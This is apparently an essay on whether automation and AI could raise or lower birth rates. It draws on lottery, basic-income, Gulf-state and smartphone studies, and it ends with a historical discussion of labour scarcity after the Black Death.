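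A pay rise has income and substitution effects that work in opposite directions. A windfall, such as a lottery prize, adds income without changing the wage. It comes closest to the case of full automation because it isolates the effect of unearned income. But lottery winners can still work for pay, so their behaviour doesn't show what happens when people lose no pay by spending time at home.

### Lottery winners

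*Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared Swedes aged 18 to 44 who won different amounts by chance. In one scratch-card game, for example, winners drew their prizes on live television, so two people who played in the same year under the same rules had the same odds of a large prize. Population registers recorded the children they had for up to ten years afterwards.

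A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, is worth between five and six years of median income. Men who won that much had 0.056 more children over the next ten years, an increase of about 14%. The estimate for women was also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or from the estimate for men. The difference between the sexes was clearest among winners over 35, which may be because women's fertility declines faster with age.

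For men and women together, the increase was 0.033 children, or about 8%. Spread over 20 years at 2% interest, the prize is worth about 61,000 kronor a year, roughly a third of median income. The 8% rise in births was therefore about a quarter of the percentage rise in income. In the first worked example on parents' time, births would have risen by a third, as much as income.

Cesarini and colleagues also put their results on the same scale as those from Taiwan and the United States. The table shows the number of extra children within five years for each $100,000 won.

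| Country | Winners' ages | Extra children per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 18–44 | 0.021 |
| Taiwan | 20–44 | 0.014 |
| United States | 25–44 | 0.001 |
| All three combined | | 0.010 |

At the combined rate, raising American fertility from 1.6 to 2.1 would take a prize of about $5 million for every woman. This estimate is rough because some births come more than five years after a win, and Tsai and colleagues found that each extra dollar had less effect when the prize was very large.

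The American result comes from the tax records of more than 888,000 winners. A later version of that study, *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025), found that births rose in the year after a win, but that after five years the winners had no more children than they would have had anyway. Only prizes above $1 million produced even a marginally significant increase.

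The people who had a baby sooner were mostly childless before the win. They were much less likely to work or study in the following years than other new parents, so they seem to have used the money to stay at home. They are the closest case in these studies to parents who have an income but no wage. They had children earlier but did not have more of them.

In Taiwan, winning a lottery prize of about $165,000 led people to have 0.06 more children on average within six years, an increase of roughly 20%. Most of these were first children. Winners who were already parents were more likely to buy homes in neighbourhoods that sent many students to leading universities, and to send their children abroad to study. This spending on existing children is consistent with the quantity-quality trade-off.

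Marriage explains part of the increase in births, about 29% in Taiwan and 20% to 40% among Swedish men. This makes it risky to apply the results to a whole society. If a man finds a wife because a prize has made him richer than other men, giving every man the same amount would not help him marry. Cesarini and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a likely upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth. Similarly, one winner can buy a larger flat, but if everyone tries to, prices go up.

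A much older lottery had a far larger effect. In 1832, the state of Georgia gave away plots of land worth about five years of an unskilled worker's pay, similar in relative value to the Swedish prize. Winners had 0.18 more children than losers. As Tsai and colleagues note, farmland may have made children's work more valuable, but shares in an automated factory would not.

### Regular payments

Since 1982, Alaska has used income from its oil fund to pay every resident a yearly dividend. Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, in *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match it before the payments began. From 1982 to 1988, Alaska had 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 than this mix, an increase of 13%. Some of the increase came from shorter gaps between births.

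The lottery results would suggest a much smaller increase. The dividend was $1,000 in the first year but between about $330 and $830 in each of the next six. One possible reason for the difference is that children also receive the dividend, including infants born in the qualifying year, so each birth brought the family another annual payment. But Alaska also went through an oil boom and bust in the 1980s, and a study of one state can't fully separate the dividend's effects from those of everything else that happened there.

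*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* reports that cash transfers to Alaskans had no effect on employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

Trials of guaranteed incomes allow cleaner comparisons. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people in place of their usual benefits. Those who stayed unemployed had about the same income as before, but those who found a job kept the payment on top of their earnings. Simanainen (2025) points out in *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* that this gave women a reason to take a job during the trial and have a baby later.

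Simanainen found that women who received the payment had fewer births, while women whose partners received it had more. Becker's theory predicts this, since a partner's payment could raise the household's income without changing what the woman would lose by staying at home. But the trial paid fewer than 1,000 women, many of them past the usual age for having children. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues evaluated the same trial in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* and found no substantial effect on births.

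Earlier trials also produced conflicting results. Dokmeci, Rainer and Schneebaum (2023), in *Economic Security and Fertility*, found that a guaranteed income in Manitoba between 1974 and 1977 made low-income households 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to have a child. In a similar trial in Gary, Indiana, births fell. According to Simanainen's review, the North American trials of the 1970s had no overall effect on births.

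Italy introduced a national minimum income in 2019. *Guaranteed Minimum Income and Fertility* (Dachille, De Paola and Nisticò, 2025) compares people on either side of the eligibility cut-off and finds no effect on births nationally. In the South, where jobs and incomes are less secure, births rose by 18% over two years. Dachille and colleagues attribute this rise to greater stability as well as the extra money.

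A two-year trial is a poor test of how people would respond to a permanent income. Raising a child takes far longer than the payments last, and people who know when the money will stop have a reason to have a baby earlier or later than they otherwise would. Still, the Italian and Manitoban results suggest that a modest payment can raise births among people whose income was previously low and uncertain.

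### When men's earnings rise

Where mothers do most of the childcare, a father's pay rise works more like a windfall than a mother's does, because it adds to the family's income with less effect on the earnings given up to care for children. *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (Kearney and Wilson, 2017) uses the American fracking boom to study such a rise. It covers 2,044 areas from 1997 to 2012 and predicts each area's oil and gas production from the location of shale deposits. Those deposits had little economic value before the new drilling methods, so they should not have influenced earlier trends in births.

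For every $1,000 of new production per resident, men's average earnings rose by 3.8% and women's by about half as much. In the most heavily drilled areas, production peaked at $500 to $600 per resident, which implies that men's earnings rose by about 2% and births by about 3%. Both married and unmarried women had more children.

Births appear to have risen faster than men's pay, but wages were not the only new income. Kearney and Wilson cite research showing that each $1 million of new oil and gas brought a county $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. Much of the increase in births may therefore have come from income that people received as owners. The estimated rise in births is also uncertain, because it became much smaller among married women and disappeared among unmarried women when Kearney and Wilson allowed each area to follow its own trend.

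### Payments for having children

Child benefits and baby bonuses also provide income without work, but only to people who have children. They typically raise birth rates by a few per cent. In 2007 Spain introduced a payment of €2,500 for each new baby. Simanainen reports that birth rates rose by 3% after the payment began and fell by 6% after the government withdrew it in 2010. Birth rates also rose briefly just before the payment ended, because fewer women had abortions.

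Such figures can exaggerate the number of extra children because of tempo effects, this time from births coming early instead of late. Suppose a country has 100,000 births a year, and a new bonus leads 5,000 couples each year to have a baby one year sooner than planned. In the first year there are 105,000 births. In the second year, 5,000 babies are missing because they were born the year before, but another 5,000 arrive early, so the total returns to 100,000. When the bonus ends, births drop to 95,000 for a year, which cancels the initial rise and leaves the total number of children unchanged.

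Few studies follow women until they have finished having children, and shorter studies suggest that much of the effect is on when women have children rather than how many they have. Salokangas and colleagues cite a review of universal child benefits from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s that found temporary increases in fertility. Kearney and Levine conclude that modest cash transfers are unlikely to change fertility substantially.

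Attaching conditions to the money can even reduce births. In 1998 Norway began paying mothers who looked after a child aged 13 to 36 months at home. Over the next four years, eligible mothers were slower to have a second baby than mothers who didn't qualify.

Payments might achieve more if they reached people before they became parents. In *Vauvasampo*, Heino, Zaretckii and colleagues (2026) propose a fund for future parents in Finland. Almost half of people there reach 30 without children, and fewer and later first births account for most of the decline in births. In the lottery studies, too, most of the response came from people who had no children yet.

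### The Gulf oil states

The citizens of the Gulf oil states come closest to being a population that lives on unearned income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares a fully automated world to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Qatari citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire as early as 50.

In the early 1970s, before oil prices soared, women in the six Gulf monarchies had between six and eight children each, according to United Nations estimates. By 2000 the average was around four in Saudi Arabia and Oman and around three in Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. It is now about 2.3 in Saudi Arabia, 2.5 in Oman and below two in the other four, including about 1.2 in the Emirates.

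The lowest of these figures are misleading because they include foreign residents, many of whom are on temporary work contracts and have few children. Citizens of the smaller states probably still average around three children. That is about half as many as in the early 1980s, but well above the rate in other countries with similar incomes.

Changes in oil income don't explain the decline. Births fell while oil was cheap in the late 1980s and 1990s, and kept falling when it became expensive again after 2003. Morocco, which has almost no oil and is several times poorer than Saudi Arabia, went from about seven children per woman to 2.2 over the same half-century. Oil money may have delayed the fall, since the Saudi rate hardly moved in the 1970s, when Tunisia's was already dropping. But Tunisia also had an active family planning programme.

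Women's schooling is a better explanation of Saudi birth rates. Saudi Arabia opened its first state schools for girls only around 1960, and women now make up about half of its university students. Oil paid for those schools and for the hospitals that reduced child deaths, so oil probably lowered births in the long run, even if the income itself encouraged larger families.

Religion may help explain why Gulf citizens still have more children than people in other rich countries, but it can't easily explain why they have half as many as their parents, who had the same religion. Iran, which also has an Islamic government, has a fertility rate far below replacement. The political scientist Michael Ross has argued that oil, more than Islam, has kept women in the region out of paid work, by raising family incomes and crowding out the export factories that employ women elsewhere. If he is right,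 oil would also have kept births up, because women would have lost less income by having children.

The Gulf is an imperfect test of how unearned income affects births, mainly because of public employment. Much of the oil money reaches citizens as salaries for secure government jobs, so most families still depend on someone going to work. Some of it also depends on having children. Kuwait, for instance, pays citizens in state jobs a monthly allowance for each child. There are only six Gulf countries, and they share a religion and many customs, so nobody can say how much each of these things affects births. Still, fifty years of generous unearned income did not prevent a very large fall in births there.

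### Three ways to share the income

No study has observed a whole society without work. Lottery winners live among people who still have jobs, most Gulf citizens have jobs, and trial participants know that the payments will end. Forecasts for full automation therefore have to extrapolate from these cases, and the results depend heavily on who receives the income.

Barnett and colleagues, whose company wants to automate all work as soon as possible, expect automation to make most people much richer. Many families already own some stocks or property, and rich countries have spent a growing share of national income on social programmes for a century. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

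Doubling everyone's income would raise American fertility by a quarter, from 1.6 to 2.0, if people responded as Swedish lottery winners did, but would hardly change it if they responded as American winners did. Parents would also no longer lose pay by spending time with their children, and the home-working studies suggest that this would add some births. A modest increase therefore seems more likely than a fall, though it may not bring fertility up to replacement level. Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, thinks either extreme is possible, with large families becoming the centre of life or new amusements pushing births even lower.

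If a modest state payment of $20,000 replaced a $60,000 wage, the household would lose two thirds of its income. If the Swedish response applied in reverse, births would fall by about 17%, from 1.6 to 1.3 per woman. This estimate leaves out the parents' extra time, which could offset some or all of the fall. But the Swedish figure comes from people who gained money, and people who lose it may react more strongly. People who had little secure income to begin with would be better off with the payment, and the results from Manitoba and southern Italy suggest they might have more children.

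With incomes this low, much would depend on whether children also received the payment. Suppose one government pays each adult $12,000 and another pays every person $8,000, including children. A couple with one child receives $24,000 from either. If each child costs $6,000 a year in goods, the couple would have this much left for themselves:

| Children | $12,000 per adult | $8,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
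| 0 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $22,000 |

Each child makes the parents poorer if only adults are paid, but leaves them slightly better off if everyone is. A child's payments would total $144,000 over 18 years, far more than the Spanish bonus, so the small effects of past bonuses may be a poor guide to the effect of paying everyone. Simanainen cites a review which found that cash transfers in poorer countries generally reduced births, except where the amount rose with the number of children.

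If a few people owned most of the capital and little was redistributed, most people would have neither a wage nor much else to live on. Barnett and colleagues accept that people without capital might starve, though they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. The owners could afford large families, but there would be too few of them to raise the average birth rate much. If 1% of women had five children each and the rest had 0.8, the average would be only 0.84.

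None of the windfall studies covers people who lose nearly everything. Births usually fall when workers lose their jobs, which suggests they would fall here too, at least at first. Very poor families in some countries have many children, but they can expect the children to work.

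## Partners, leisure and changing priorities

Birth rates have fallen in nearly all rich countries. Among the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the median fertility rate fell from 1.71 in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023, as Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) report in *Wide and Shallow*. Israel was the only member still above replacement. Wages, house prices and family policies differ greatly between these countries, so costs that depend on them can't easily explain such a widespread fall.

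Policies that change those costs have also had little effect. In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, Kearney and Levine (2026) cite studies of paid parental leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria, none of which found an effect on completed fertility. They estimate that paying American households with women of childbearing age $8,500, a tenth of the median income, would raise the fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69 at most. Spending $280 billion on childcare would raise it only to 1.64. If the $280 billion is a yearly cost, each additional birth would cost about $6 million.

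This is a serious objection to a purely economic account, but it has limits. Women's pay and schooling have risen in most of these countries, so the common cause could still be economic. And a payment that covers a small part of the cost of a child can't show what would happen if parents' work lost all its value. Kearney and Levine accept that large, lasting changes in prices and incomes might matter.

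### Shifting priorities

Kearney and Levine argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life. They keep Becker's idea that people choose how many children to have within a budget of time and money, but add that the choice depends on their generation's norms and opportunities. People weigh having a child against travel, friendships, hobbies and online entertainment as well as paid work. As these alternatives improve, parents give up more by having a child, even if wages and nursery fees stay the same.

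In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults said a career they enjoy was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, 61% said the same about close friends, and only 26% said so about having children. One survey can't show that priorities have changed, because people might have given similar answers in 1970.

Births by cohort are better evidence of a lasting change than yearly rates. Each recent cohort of American women has had fewer children by a given age than the one before. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, calculate that women born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by age 33 and would reach about 2.0 at 2023 birth rates, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975. So far, the fall is much smaller than the yearly rate of 1.6 suggests.

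Other people's choices also affect how many children someone has. Kearney and Levine cite research showing that workers have fewer children when their colleagues do, and that Brazilian soap operas featuring small families reduced births. These influences can amplify a small initial change. Suppose each person has 0.3 fewer children when the average among their friends falls by one. If something directly reduces everyone's number of children by 0.1, the total fall is 0.1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

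A critic at the Manhattan Institute thought Kearney and Levine's reading of the evidence was fair but their conclusion was vague. The theory also risks being circular, since anyone who has fewer children can be described as having different priorities. It needs a measure of what people want that is separate from what they do.

*What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses American survey data on whether women want a child, or another child. It compares generations at the same age and finds a sharp fall in this desire only in Gen Z, the youngest generation surveyed. Births had been falling for years before that generation grew up. But people can want children and still put other things first for so long that they never have them, so the finding doesn't rule out shifting priorities among older women.

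### Dads and duds

Women may also have fewer children because they can't find a partner who will share the work of raising them. In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), the economist Claudia Goldin argues that better education, jobs and reproductive rights gave women more control over whether to marry and have children. If a woman has a child with a man who leaves the work to her, she may lose much of the income her education would have earned her. She has to judge in advance whether he will share the work, which Goldin describes as telling the "dads" from the "duds".

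Suppose a woman values a career without children at 80 points, a career and a child with a helpful partner at 130, and a child without a career, because her partner is unhelpful, at 60. She can expect to gain from having a child if the chance that her partner will help is above 29%. Now suppose better jobs add 20 points to both outcomes in which she keeps her career. Having a child with a helpful partner is still worth 50 points more to her than having no child, but the chance that he will help now has to be above 44%.

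Goldin argues that this problem is worst where economies grew suddenly. Women there moved quickly into better jobs, while men still benefited from their parents' division of housework and had little reason to give it up. Jobs that demand very long hours make the problem worse, because a couple who share childcare equally may both have to turn them down. Kearney and Levine cite a study that fits this account, which found that couples were likely to have a child only if both wanted one, and that in countries with low fertility it was often the woman who didn't want another.

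### Cheap childlessness and expensive third children

It is less clear that careers explain falling births among women who never had a career. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall has come mostly from countries outside the rich world and from women with little money or schooling, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They argue that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, so they conjecture that modern life makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third.

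A pension makes childlessness less risky, and a third child may require a larger home. The average number of children can fall a good deal if slightly more women have none and slightly fewer have a third. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two and 30 have three, an average of 1.9. If ten of the women with three children had only two, and ten of those with two had none, the average would be 1.6. Forty women would still have two children, so the most common family size would be unchanged.

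These explanations differ on what people want. Kearney and Levine's implies that many people would choose other pursuits even with an ideal partner. Goldin's implies that women would have more children if they could rely on men. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's requires only that the costs of different family sizes change, not that values change or that men be unreliable. It also covers birth rates in poor countries, which Kearney and Levine don't try to explain. Goldin suggests that women's growing autonomy reduced births in Brazil, India and Mexico too, but does not examine those countries closely.

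Data on couples don't settle whether a shortage of suitable partners explains the fall in births. In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute about 70% of the fall in children per American adult aged 25 to 44 since 2003 to fewer people being married, and the rest to smaller families among married people. That would fit a shortage of partners, but they also cite a Finnish study in which about three quarters of the fall in first births after 2010 came from people who already lived with a partner.

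The theories also imply different effects of automation on birth rates. If there were no careers to protect, women would lose less by having a child with an unhelpful partner, so Goldin's mismatch would matter less. People whose priorities have shifted could spend their free time on friends and entertainment instead of children. A generous income without work might make a third child affordable, but people could also still live comfortably without children.

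### Did smartphones reduce births?

A new technology that spread to many countries at once, such as the smartphone, could explain why births fell in so many of them. In the United States, births per woman of childbearing age fell by 22% between 2007, when Apple released the iPhone, and 2024.

Until February 2011, the American iPhone worked only on AT&T's network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) therefore compares 914 counties where the network reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10%. It uses two methods, which give more weight either to low-coverage counties that resemble the high-coverage ones in race, urbanisation and voting, or to those where births had followed a similar trend. The table shows the estimated effect on births between 2008 and 2011.

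| Women's age | Matching on characteristics | Matching on past trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not statistically significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not statistically significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not statistically significant) | −2.5% |

Applied nationally, these estimates attribute 33% to 52% of the fall in births from 2007 to 2011 to the iPhone. The share is this large partly because births to women over 30 rose, which made the net fall smaller. The estimates attribute only 20% to 35% of the fall among women under 30 to the iPhone, but they also imply that births to women over 30 would have risen more without it. The fall attributed to the iPhone is two to three births per 1,000 women, out of a total fall of about 15 by 2024.

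The Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026) questions whether a phone owned by less than 6% of adults in 2010 could have had such a large effect on births. Ownership was higher among people in their early twenties, at about one in eight by May 2011. Myers and Hooper calculate that in about 27% of potential couples in covered areas, at least one person had an iPhone. Births among those couples would have had to fall by 14% to 37% to produce the estimated effect. That is a large fall, though a smaller one would be enough if phones also changed the lives of people who didn't own one, for instance because their friends stopped holding parties.

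AT&T's choice of where to build its network is a bigger problem. Jenn Dowd points out in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that the covered counties were richer and more urban, so many other things could have reduced births there. On average, 66% of people in covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in uncovered ones. After Myers and Hooper matched covered and uncovered counties on their characteristics, the 1,399 uncovered counties had an effective sample size of only 77. Births to young women in the covered counties also began to fall in 2006, before anyone had an iPhone, and there was no detectable effect among Black women.

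On the other hand, Myers and Hooper found no similar fall in births in 2008 and 2009 among young women in areas covered by Verizon or Sprint, which had fast mobile internet but no iPhone. This makes it less likely that their result only reflects a trend in places with good mobile internet. The iPhone probably reduced births among young women somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

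*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* offers a reason why the effect could be sudden. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume that teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. If m is the share of friends who socialise by phone and p is the price of a phone, a teenager gets

(1 − m) from meeting in person and 1.5 + 2m − p from the phone.

The thresholds below use the parameters from the paper's illustration and leave out differences in taste. When everyone meets in person, switching to the phone is worthwhile only if the price, p, is below 0.5. Once everyone has switched, meeting in person is worthwhile only if p is above 3.5. A gradual fall in price can therefore end in-person socialising abruptly, and a small rise won't bring it back.

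Teenage births fell faster after about 2007 in many of the 128 countries studied. In England and Wales, where contraception was free throughout, the yearly fall in conceptions among under-18s increased from 1.3% to 8.9%. American teenagers spent 68 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 38 in 2019.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use differences in terrain to estimate the effect of mobile internet, because hills make phone masts and cables more expensive to install. They estimate that ten percentage points more 4G coverage in an American county reduced teenage births by roughly 9% by 2018. Extrapolating from no coverage to full coverage gives a fall of about 62%, which would leave little of the decline in teenage births for other causes to explain. Hilly counties also have lower incomes, and controlling for income shrinks the estimate by about 65%. The researchers reject that adjustment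 because poor internet access may itself lower incomes, but terrain could also affect incomes in other ways.

*Wide and Shallow* extends the argument to adults. Phones make casual contact very easy, so people spend less time on the close relationships that lead to children. In the paper's model, American fertility would have fallen 43% less if the relative price of phones had stayed at its 2007 level. This figure depends on how the model represents relationships, so it is weaker evidence than the county comparisons.

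Even if phones caused most of the fall in teenage births, AI could not cause another fall as large, because too few teenage births remain. American women aged 15 to 19 had 41.5 births per 1,000 in 2007 and about 12 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, women have an average of 0.06 children during those five years of age, so ending teenage births would reduce the national fertility rate only from about 1.6 to 1.55. Any large further fall in the national rate would have to come from women aged 20 or older.

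### Dating by algorithm

Adserà identifies four ways AI could affect births: work, fertility treatment, the choice of partners, and information about family life. Only the first depends mainly on what happens to jobs.

Among American heterosexual couples who met in 2017, 39% met online, compared with about 4% of those who met in the mid-1990s. Marriage became less common over the same period, so making partners easier to find has not been enough to produce more lasting couples. *Wide and Shallow* cites a study that found the spread of the dating app Tinder through American colleges increased casual sex but had no effect on long-term relationships.

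Better partner recommendations might help with the mismatch that Goldin describes. Adserà cites German research in which highly educated women were more likely to marry if they met men online, partly because they could find partners with similar views about equality. Another study found that couples who met online shared routine housework more equally. These couples may have differed from others to begin with, but an app that identified men who share housework would be useful to women deciding whether to have a child.

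The same software can widen inequality. If it mostly pairs graduates with graduates, two good incomes end up in one household, while people with insecure jobs may struggle to find a partner. Births could then rise among graduates and fall among everyone else.

### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Daniel Hess, a campaigner for higher birth rates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that these apps will almost certainly reduce births, even if users see them only as entertainment. Their replies are always patient, and users don't have to give anything in return. Hess offers no data on how many people the apps keep from dating, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no reliable estimate.

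The effect of AI companions on births depends on how many people stop looking for a partner because of them. The number of users would overstate this, because some would have stayed single anyway. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would all have formed couples, but ten of the men settle for a chatbot instead. Ten women are left without a partner, so there are 90 couples. If ten women also settle for a chatbot, there can still be 90 couples. Companions that appealed only to men could therefore reduce births as much as ones that appealed to both sexes. If only people in couples had children, this 10% drop in couples would lower a fertility rate of 1.6 to 1.44.

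Evidence about phones makes some displacement plausible. Myers and Hooper report that time spent with friends fell by more than half among Americans aged 20 to 24 between 2003 and 2024, and that people in their late twenties became less likely to have had sex in the past month. But those are national trends with many possible causes. AI companions will be harder to study than the early iPhone because people everywhere can download them at the same time, leaving no counties without access for comparison.

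### Personalised media

Television and other media can raise or lower the number of births. Besides the Brazilian soap operas, Kearney and Levine cite their own research showing that an American reality series about the difficulties of teenage pregnancy reduced teenage births. Other studies found that papal statements encouraged births.

Unlike a soap opera, which shows everyone the same family, a social media feed can show each viewer different material. Adserà notes that these feeds offer personalised advice on the right age to have children and on what children cost, and that women may see more of this, including advertisements for egg freezing. Someone who lingers on videos of exhausted parents may get more of them. Researchers do not yet know how such feeds affect the number of children people want or have.

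AI could also produce more engaging entertainment. Americans aged 25 to 34 spent about 16 minutes a day on games and other computer leisure in 2003 and 50 minutes in 2024. As in the model of parents' time, having a baby becomes less attractive when free time is more enjoyable, even if the parents' pay stays the same.

### Fertility treatment

Some people have fewer children than they want for medical reasons. Bradley and colleagues found that American women in every generation since the baby boomers have had more difficulty conceiving or carrying a pregnancy than earlier generations had at the same age. Part of the increase could come from women trying to conceive later and discovering problems that earlier generations never noticed because they had already had their children.

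In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics increasingly use AI to adjust hormone doses, assess sperm and eggs, and choose which embryo to transfer. Better choices can spare patients failed attempts, but choosing among embryos can't help patients who have no healthy ones. Apps that predict ovulation may also help couples conceive without treatment.

AI improvements to IVF would probably have little effect on national birth rates. Suppose 4% of births result from IVF, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and patients try up to three times. About 66% would succeed, rising to about 74% if AI raised the chance per attempt to 36%. IVF births would rise by 12%, but total births by only 0.5%, or from 1.60 to 1.61 per woman. Cheaper treatment could matter more if it reached people who can't now afford it, but Adserà warns that the benefits could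 go mainly to wealthy and well-educated couples. If people trusted the technology too much and postponed having children, some would wait until it could no longer help them.

### Could free time make families more central?

In the optimistic case, AI would remove several obstacles to having children at once. Parents would have more time, machines would do more of the housework, and nobody would have to choose between a career and a child. Kearney and Levine think births will rise substantially only if parenthood becomes more attractive to people when they plan their lives. Many people who now look to a career for fulfilment could find it in raising children instead. If friends followed one another's example, a small rise in births could grow in the same way as a small fall.

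Hess mentions that childcare robots and better matchmaking could raise births, but thinks AI is more likely to reduce them, because contraception, television and smartphones did. That list is selective, since economists have also credited household appliances with contributing to the baby boom, and working from home seems to have raised births. Appliances and working from home saved parents time, while television and phones gave people other ways to spend it, and AI could do both.

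Hess also quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who imagines AI cutting young graduates' pay while AI companions offer them affection whenever they want it. In that pessimistic case, people would have less money for a family and could more easily avoid starting one. The optimistic case requires people to have both free time and a secure income, and even then they might not spend the time on children. American lottery winners who left work after having a baby had children sooner but did not have more of them.

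Dating software, AI companions, personalised media and fertility treatment would affect births even if AI changed no jobs. Companions and entertainment could have the largest effect because they compete for the evenings of nearly every young adult, though the evidence for this is still indirect. People would have their days free for family life only if they no longer needed to work. AI could therefore start to reduce births well before it gives parents more time.

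## When fewer workers means better-paid workers

Whatever the reasons for falling births, employers will eventually have fewer young adults to hire. Whether this gives the remaining workers more bargaining power, as many people expect, depends on two things that are easy to confuse: how scarce workers are, and how hard it is to replace them with something else.

A hospital with 200 nurses can easily replace any one of them. But it can't treat patients without nurses, so the nurses have a lot of bargaining power if they act together. The last lamplighter in a town has no other lamplighters to compete with, but that no longer helps him bargain once the council installs electric lights.

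### How far scarcity can raise wages

Suppose an economy produces

K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where K is capital, including land and buildings, and L is the number of workers. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is

(2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3).

If the workforce halves and capital stays the same, each remaining worker has twice as much capital to work with, so the wage rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. Total output falls by 37%.

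Now suppose employers can rent any number of machines that do the same work for 10% more than the old wage. Nobody rents one while workers are plentiful. When the workforce halves, wages rise by only 10%, because employers would rent machines rather than pay workers more than that. The machines end up doing as much work as a quarter of the original workforce did, and the labour share drops from 67% to 44%.

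| Cost of the machine compared with the old wage | Wage change if half the workers remain | Wage change if a quarter remain |
|---|---|---|
| No machine exists | +26% | +59% |
| 30% more | +26% | +30% |
| 10% more | +10% | +10% |
| 10% less | −10% | −10% |

Wages can't rise above the cost of the machine that could do the same work, however few workers remain. In the last row, workers are scarcer than ever but earn less than before. Most real machines do only part of a job, so the limit applies only to that part, and people may still earn more for the rest.

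Capital can also move or wear out. When the workforce halves, the return on capital falls by 37%, because each building or machine has fewer people using it. Owners then invest less or invest abroad, so capital per worker falls back towards its old level, and wages fall with it. In standard growth theory, the whole 26% wage gain eventually disappears. Land doesn't wear out or move abroad, so farm workers can keep their gains for longer.

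### The Black Death

The plague reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population within about two years. Later outbreaks kept the numbers down. By 1450 England had around two million people, compared with nearly five million before the plague, and a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much.

That is more than the formula predicts. With 2.4 times as much land per worker, the wage should have risen by 34%, or by 55% if land accounted for half of output instead of a third. Workers' greater freedom to leave a bad employer may explain some of the difference. No machine could reap a field, so there was no ceiling of the kind in the table. But landowners could turn fields into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer people.

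English landowners also tried to control labourers by law. Laws of 1349 and 1351 required labourers to work for the wages they had earned before the plague, and punished those who left before their contracts ended. The courts fined thousands of people, but employers who were short of workers often paid more anyway. Over the next 150 years, serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate, largely disappeared from England.

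In parts of eastern Europe, lords tightened their hold on peasants instead. A Polish law of 1496 restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week. By the seventeenth century many Polish peasants owed three days or more. Russia bound its peasants to the land permanently in 1649.

These laws came 150 to 300 years after the plague, so they are weak evidence about its effects. A 2022 study of ancient pollen by Adam Izdebski and colleagues suggests that farming in Poland kept expanding through the plague years, which is unlikely if half the farmers had died. But eastern Europe had few people for its land even without the plague, so it is still a useful example of what can happen when workers are scarce.

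### Higher pay or more force

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of workers can lead to serfdom. Where good land is plentiful and peasants can move, a family can farm for itself and keep the whole harvest. A landowner who wants to hire that family has to offer as much, which leaves no profit. Landowners can then live without working only if the state stops peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can.

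Domar recognised that England was a problem for this argument, since serfdom declined there after the plague even though landowners had the same motive to enforce it. He concluded that a shortage of labour gives landowners a reason to impose serfdom, but whether they succeed depends on politics.

Six years later the historian Robert Brenner argued that population decline could not explain why peasants became freer in western Europe and less free in the east. He attributed the difference to politics. Western villages had long-established institutions through which peasants could resist their lords together. In much of the east, lords had organised the settlement of the land, and villages were weaker. Brenner's account risks being circular, because historians may judge how strong the peasants were by whether they won.

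Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed in a 2011 model how a labour shortage can either increase or reduce coercion. Employers in the model can get people to work by paying them, threatening them, or both. Scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, so employers gain more by forcing people to work harder. But scarcity also gives workers better options elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold by force.

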